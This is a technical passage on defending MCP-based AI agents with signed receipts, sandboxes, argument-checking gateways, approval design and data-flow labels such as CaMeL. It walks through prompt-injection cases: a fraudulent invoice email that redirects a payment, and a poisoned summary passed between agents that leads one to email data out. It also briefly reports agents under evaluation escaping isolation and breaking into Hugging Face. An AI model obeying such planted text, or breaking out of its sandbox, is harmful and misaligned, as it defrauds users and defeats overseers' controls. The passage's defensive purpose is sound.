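The hardware does not check whether the agent did the job. *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between agents, points out that a job can have a complete and properly attested record of tool calls even if the agent failed to do it.

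### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a stated program produced a certain result without revealing the program's private inputs. The currency converter could prove that it multiplied the amount by its exchange rate correctly, and an auditor could check that calculation without trusting the converter's operator or a chip. The proof would not show that the exchange rate was right, and a similar proof for an email tool would not show that an email's contents were honest.

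These proofs are practical for small calculations. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) used them to check how a model provider had counted a customer's usage. Proving a tenth of the calls in a batch of 100 requests took 124 milliseconds per request on average. The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of proofs, so proving every call would take about 1.2 seconds per request.

Proving general programs takes much longer. In *Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), one multi-step business process took 466 seconds, of which generating the proofs took 99.6% and the work itself took less than two seconds.

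| Method | Published cost | What an auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt signed by the server | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to check | The server and its key |
| TLS notarization | 4.0 to 14.9 s a session | The notary and the server |
| Trusted hardware | 1 to 1.3 times the normal running time | The chip and the program inside it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 100 to 10,000 times the normal running time | The mathematics and the source of the inputs |

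The last two rows are rough estimates from *VET Your Agent*, and the tests behind the other rows used different tasks, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. For the firm's daily invoices, a signed receipt is the only one of the four that a server could add to every call with almost no delay and no special equipment.

### What vendors offer now

Figuera surveyed the available products and proposals at the end of May 2026. Widely used monitoring services such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect records from inside the agent's software. Several smaller projects sign their records:

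| Project | Who signs |
|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The platform that runs the agent |
| Pipelock | A separate program run by the agent's operator |
| protect-mcp | Whoever runs the proxy between agent and server |
| Attested Intelligence | A gateway under the operator's control |
| Signet | The MCP server, with its own key, since version 0.4 |

In most of these systems, the party whose agent is being examined holds the signing key. This is enough to catch a call that the model invented, but not to convince the firm's insurer. Signet is the exception, although Figuera's comparison table lists it as lacking signatures by the receiving server, which contradicts the description in the text. Signing by an independent third party is planned for Pipelock.

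Nobody had adopted Sello when Figuera wrote. Issuing receipts burdens server operators but mostly benefits their customers. A large customer could require receipts in its contract, but a small firm has little power to do so.

There is also no agreed format. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes one in which the caller can sign the same record as the server, so that neither can easily deny the exchange later. A second proposal, Proof-of-Behavior, combines signed receipts with a hash chain. A third, AER-1, is the format that Epistemic Guard can read and write. All three are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, and which have no official standing. There is little research on the subject either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing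 what agents do and found few reports of records protected against tampering.

### Why keep receipts at all

None of these methods stops the fraudulent email, which is the easiest attack for an outsider to try. Receipts are still useful, mainly for working out afterwards what happened. Without them, a firm that has lost 1,200 euros may not know whether the model misread the invoice, a gateway changed it or it came that way from the supplier's mailbox. A receipt and a stored copy of the email would show that the attacker's account number was already there when the mail server returned the message. The firm could then warn the supplier and search for other invoices with the same number. OPSShield lacked this kind of record, and its incomplete logs did not show how its attacker got in.

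Receipts also catch tool calls that the assistant reports but never made, and they add only milliseconds of delay. This is valuable even if nobody attacks the firm, since an employee who believes the assistant has paid an invoice may not check until the supplier complains. The false alarms in Maxwell's live test suggest limiting the check at first to a few important claims, such as completed payments, and matching them to the exact names of the firm's tools.

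A receipt can also give the host a reliable label for the origin of each piece of text. The sender of an email may claim to be the finance director, but the receipt records only that `read_message` returned the text from the mailbox. The host can attach that origin to the text without relying on the model, then apply a policy that keeps account numbers found in emails out of `send_payment` until an employee confirms them.

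## Sandboxes, allowlists and data-flow rules

Sandboxes, allowlists and data-flow rules limit the damage when an attacker deceives the model or gets malicious code onto the computer. For example, a data-flow rule can keep account numbers found in emails out of `send_payment`, even when an email has deceived the model.

### Sandboxes for local servers

The free currency converter needs an amount, a currency and an exchange rate. If the firm runs it as an ordinary program, it can also read the employee's files. A sandbox removes the permissions the converter doesn't need. The main types of sandbox differ in how they treat the kernel, the core part of the operating system that controls access to files, memory and the network.

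| Sandbox | What it blocks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules, such as AppArmor or SELinux | Files, network addresses and system functions outside a list | Somebody has to write the list and keep it current |
| Container | Files and programs outside the container | Setup for each folder and address the server needs, and some risk of escape through the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | The same, plus direct use of the computer's own kernel | More memory and slower starts |
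| WebAssembly | Everything except the functions that the surrounding program supplies | Developers have to compile the server for it, and many existing libraries don't work there |

The NSA recommends operating-system rules for isolating each tool, and says a server that doesn't need sensitive files or internal networks should have no access to them. With the container software Docker, the firm could start the converter like this:

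```
docker run -i --rm --network none --read-only --user 1000 currency-converter
```

The `-i` option lets the host exchange messages with the server, and `--rm` deletes the container when it stops. The other options cut off network access, make the container's files read-only and run the program without administrator rights. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, uses similar settings and adds a time limit.

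A sandbox without network access stops a fake server from downloading malware, but it also stops a legitimate currency converter from fetching today's exchange rate. The firm would have to permit one address and maintain that exception. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

A sandbox also can't take away a permission that the tool needs for its job. A tool that sends mail has to reach the mail provider, so a deceived model can still use it to send a confidential message to an attacker. The hidden copying in postmark-mcp would have worked in a sandbox too. A remote server runs on somebody else's computer, so the firm can't sandbox it and can control only the data that the firm sends to it.

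### Gateways, allowlists and argument rules

A gateway sits between the host and its servers and checks each call before passing it on. Its simplest rule is an allowlist, like the tool list in Metere's Attested Tool-Server Admission. But the firm's assistant needs `send_payment`, so the tool's name can't separate a proper payment from a fraudulent one. Rules for the arguments do more:

```yaml
default: deny
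read_message: allow
send_payment:
  payee: must be in the supplier register
  amount: at most 2,000 euros
  reference: the word "Invoice" and four digits
```

The first line blocks every tool that isn't on the list. The payee rule blocks payments to the attacker's account, and the amount rule limits the loss from any one payment. The reference rule leaves almost no room for stolen text in the payment reference.

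A gateway has to check what an argument refers to as well as how it is written. In 1,350 trials of a gate that limited which files an agent could delete, Leong found that agents tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted area, but no file there was lost. In 34 of these attempts, the path led through a symbolic link, a filename that points to a file elsewhere, and checking only the path's text would have allowed the deletion.

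A rule can also be correct but too weak. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into gates for tool calls. The system was tested on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. In the banking tasks, planted instructions succeeded 46.5% of the time against a Gemma model without the gates and never with them. However, some of the payments the attacker ordered still went to known payees, and AgentDojo did not count these as successful attacks. The firm's payee rule has the same weakness, because it would not block a payment that planted text had redirected to the wrong supplier.

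A system can also choose the permitted tools for each task before the agent reads anything from outside. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates how four simple defences performed on AgentDojo with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. When a model picked the tools in advance, attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, compared with 67.1% without a defence. The attack success rate was 40.2% with untrusted text marked and 25.4% with the user's request repeated. A classifier that looked for planted instructions reduced the rate to 7.9% but cut completed tasks to 42.1%.

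Choosing tools in advance adds little overhead, but it doesn't protect the invoice payment, because that payment requires both `read_message` and `send_payment`, the two tools the attacker needs.

Allowlists suit jobs with few legitimate destinations. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) compares defences on 20 attacked and 20 ordinary tasks adapted from AgentDojo. A list of permitted domains stopped attacks about as well as stricter checks on arguments did. It also let every ordinary task through, while the stricter checks rejected a quarter of them. The tasks used few legitimate domains. In a separate set of attacks written to get around the defences, allowlist-style rules let through all 15 that changed a recipient.

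The firm can also limit outgoing network traffic with a filtering proxy, which the NSA suggests should permit only specific addresses and access methods. This works for a converter that needs one rate provider, but less well for a service with many users, such as GitHub, where an agent can copy private code into a public project without contacting any other address. A gateway that parses MCP could check which project a call targets, but the NSA warned in May 2026 that such products were still limited and immature.

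### How people approve calls

A gateway can ask the employee to approve calls that its rules neither allow nor forbid. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

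A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human review would have added little, because the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed.

Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A shell command is also harder to judge than a payee and an amount, so an accounts clerk might catch far more than 13.6% of fraudulent payments, though a long series of requests would probably tire the clerk too.

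The approval requests themselves can also be a problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links user review to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do, with some reports in both groups. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people who keep approving may be tired or under deadline pressure, so a host shouldn't read repeated approval as growing trust. Users who turn on automatic approval may still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned it on more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

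One remedy is to ask users fewer, more precise questions. In many MCP hosts, "Always Allow" covers a whole tool, so a user who chooses it when emailing a brochure also approves later emails with any attachment to any recipient. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present ConLeash, a program that offers narrower choices, such as allowing files from one folder to go to one recipient. ConLeash describes each tool call by what the call reads, where the result goes, how sensitive the data is and what the call changes. It asks again only when a call goes beyond what the user has approved.

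On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking the user and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the approved limits. It added 8.2 milliseconds per step. On 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded the limits (95.5%). In a study, 16 people granted lasting permissions with these limits 3.5 times as often as they granted lasting tool-wide permissions in the ordinary interface. The design assumes that servers are honest, so it would not catch a converter whose code does something other than what the call describes.

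The other remedy is to let a classifier decide whether to approve each action. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described risk-based approval as an academic idea with no production use. By August, Anthropic had made its classifier the default in Claude Code for several subscription plans. Li and colleagues object that a model's decisions are opaque and can vary between runs.

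In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted-text attacks succeeded against its newest models with the classifier on. Without the classifier, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models themselves resisted nearly all of the attacks. In a separate test, the improved classifier still missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it. A classifier can spare the employee many questions, but the firm should also keep fixed limits on payments.

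### Tool annotations: hints or rules

A policy requires information about what each tool can do. An MCP server can provide this with four annotations: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with anything outside its own system. If the server leaves them out, the client should assume the less safe answer for each. These defaults will often apply, since Shi and colleagues found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools (17.5%).

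The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol have argued about the value of tool annotations from the start. Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server. As a compromise, the specification defines all annotations as hints, which clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. The maintainers recommend sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee, since a server can label a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files.

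GitHub and OpenAI staff have jointly proposed new annotations for trust and sensitivity, based on gaps they found when running MCP in production. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested using annotations to mark which tools supply each part of the lethal trifecta, so that the host could block combinations of all three.

A policy can safely use hints from unknown servers if they can only make its rules stricter. The host asks for confirmation if the free converter marks a tool as destructive but ignores a read-only mark, so the converter's author gains nothing by lying. For a server the firm runs, the host can accept the read-only hint and skip the confirmation. Model Context Protocol also suggests a session-wide rule that blocks tools that reach outside systems once the agent has read private data.

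### Following an account number through a payment

The supplier register creates a problem when the firm gains a new supplier. The payee rule blocks a proper payment even if the employee typed in the account number, but relaxing the rule would also admit a number from a fraudulent email. Data-flow control can treat the two numbers differently because it records where each one came from. The invoice payment would run as follows:

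1. The employee asks the assistant to pay the invoice in message `msg-118`. The host labels this request as trusted.
2. The model writes the whole plan before it reads the email:

```python
email = read_message("msg-118")
invoice = extract(email, ["amount", "account"])
send_payment(invoice.amount, invoice.account)
```

3. The host runs the first line and labels the email as untrusted and private. A receipt could confirm where the text came from.
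4. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the amount and the account number. Both keep the email's labels.
5. Before the last line runs, the host checks the rule for `send_payment`, which requires a trusted account number. It finds an untrusted one and refuses the payment.

Text planted in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never sees it. It can still make the second model extract the wrong account number, so the extracted number has to keep its label.

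The labels follow simple arithmetic. If higher numbers mean more private or more trusted, a value made from two inputs gets:

privacy = max(p₁, p₂)

trust = min(t₁, t₂)

The result of combining two inputs is as private as the more private input and only as trusted as the less trusted one. A tool may receive the result only if it is no more private than the tool allows and at least as trusted as the tool requires. The privacy rule would also keep text from the mailbox out of a payment's reference line.

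Labels must cover decisions as well as data. Suppose the plan pays a supplier listed in the register only if the email contains the word "urgent". The account number is trustworthy, but whoever wrote the email decides whether the payment happens. In Girrens and Wang's design, every step that depends on such a condition therefore inherits the condition's label.

The plan can pay the legitimate invoice by taking the account number from the supplier register, which only staff can edit. The amount still comes from the email, so the host needs a separate rule for each argument, such as one that accepts an untrusted amount up to the value of the order. SPA doesn't yet support separate rules, because a single untrusted argument blocks the whole call. For a new supplier, the employee could confirm the account number by telephone, and the host would then raise the number's trust level.

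Stored data also has to keep its label. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent saves a fraudulent invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the label with the invoice and shows the planning model only a description of the file.

### CaMeL and the systems that followed

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025). Its planning model writes a Python program, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks.

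In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with several cooperating agents. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under one coordinator and ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
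| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL did so when one agent passed work to another. In one demonstration, the coordinator summarised job applications from a database and included the summary in its request to a messaging agent. The summary contained a planted order to email the data to an outsider, and the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but the label marking the summary as untrusted was lost when the coordinator passed it on.

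Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' fix, splits each request into an instruction and a set of data. The instruction must not contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the data. The design covers agents arranged in a hierarchy, but not yet agents that deal with each other as equals, such as the firm's assistant and the supplier's billing agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, so the results show only that planted text could not change the plan. A false account number could still have reached a payment tool. Girrens and Wang tested labels, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano. With a fixed plan and no labels, four of 949 AgentDojo attacks succeeded (0.4%). Adding labels stopped all four but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

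The tradeoff is better than it looks because AgentDojo understates what labels can do. Its attacks mainly plant instructions, and a fixed plan already stops most of those. Labels can also help against attacks that contain no instructions, such as a fraudulent invoice with a false account number.

### Why secure agents finish fewer tasks

In SPA, the labels stopped about 53% of runs before any tool call, typically because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. Many legitimate tasks do this, such as paying an amount stated in an email. Rules for individual arguments could allow some of these tasks, but someone would have to write them for each tool.

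Peters-Gill and colleagues set no data policies, so CaMeL's losses have a different cause. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss averaged 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

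Most failures occurred because the model had committed to a plan before it saw the data. If the invoice turns out to be in an attachment to the supplier's email, the agent can't pay it unless the plan included a step for opening attachments. Developers also have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the model writes code to process results it hasn't seen.

Labels can also spread too far. A cautious system gives each new value the labels of everything the model has read, so after one untrusted email almost nothing counts as trusted. *Sightline* (2026) calls this "label creep" and tries to identify which inputs actually influenced a tool call. In tests with an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B, this method removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a strict policy still blocked all 34 attack calls. The method also missed real influences in some runs, at a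 reported rate of 3.9%, so an attacker might look for wording that makes a label disappear.

Garby and colleagues, cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues, found that CaMeL's tracking can treat a value as trusted even when untrusted data determined which branch of the program set it. Multi-CaMeL has the same flaw because it uses an extended version of CaMeL's interpreter.

Tool poisoning also remains possible, because the planning model normally reads the tool definitions before it writes the plan. SPA has an optional mode that hides the definitions from the planning model. The model first invents the tools the request seems to need, and the system then looks for installed tools that match. About three quarters of runs failed at matching. The agent completed 14.1% of tasks without labels and 6.7% with them, so for now the firm is better off reviewing and pinning its tool definitions.

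### Threats that products leave uncovered

*MCP-DPT* compares 49 attacks with 13 existing defences, most of them scanners, gateways and monitoring tools. Eleven of the 13 cover tool poisoning. None covers control-flow hijacking (in which planted text changes the order or choice of tool calls), poisoned messages between agents, or attempts to exhaust the host's resources.

CaMeL, which was designed to prevent control-flow hijacking, is not among the 13 products in the comparison. Multi-CaMeL addresses one kind of poisoned message. The products do not yet match these research prototypes in defending against the two threats. Resource exhaustion is easier to limit with ordinary controls, such as a cap on the number of calls or a time limit on each tool.

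In this comparison, an attack counts as "covered" if a defence is in a suitable place to detect, block or limit it, regardless of how often the defence works. For example, *MCP-DPT* credits mcp-scan with covering tool poisoning, but that scanner missed nearly all the malicious servers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. *MCP-DPT* is also inconsistent about network attacks. Only one product offers any protection according to its text, but its summary table lists three. The threats with no defence are therefore a better guide than the percentages.

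### Testing the barriers

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a gateway works, because the model may have refused the attack before the gateway had anything to block. GPT-5.5 had a 0.0% attack success rate even without CaMeL. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that bypasses the model's judgement. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserts the attacker's call directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. If the gateway allows that call, its rules have a weakness.

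Isolation needs the same kind of test. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a July security evaluation had communicated with one another and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The firm can run simple versions of both tests. With a test copy of the payment server, it can send its gateway a payment to an unknown account and confirm that the gateway refuses it. It can also have a harmless program inside the converter's sandbox try to open a file outside it and contact a forbidden address. Both tests are worth repeating whenever somebody adds a server or changes a rule, because an exception for one tool may open a route for another.
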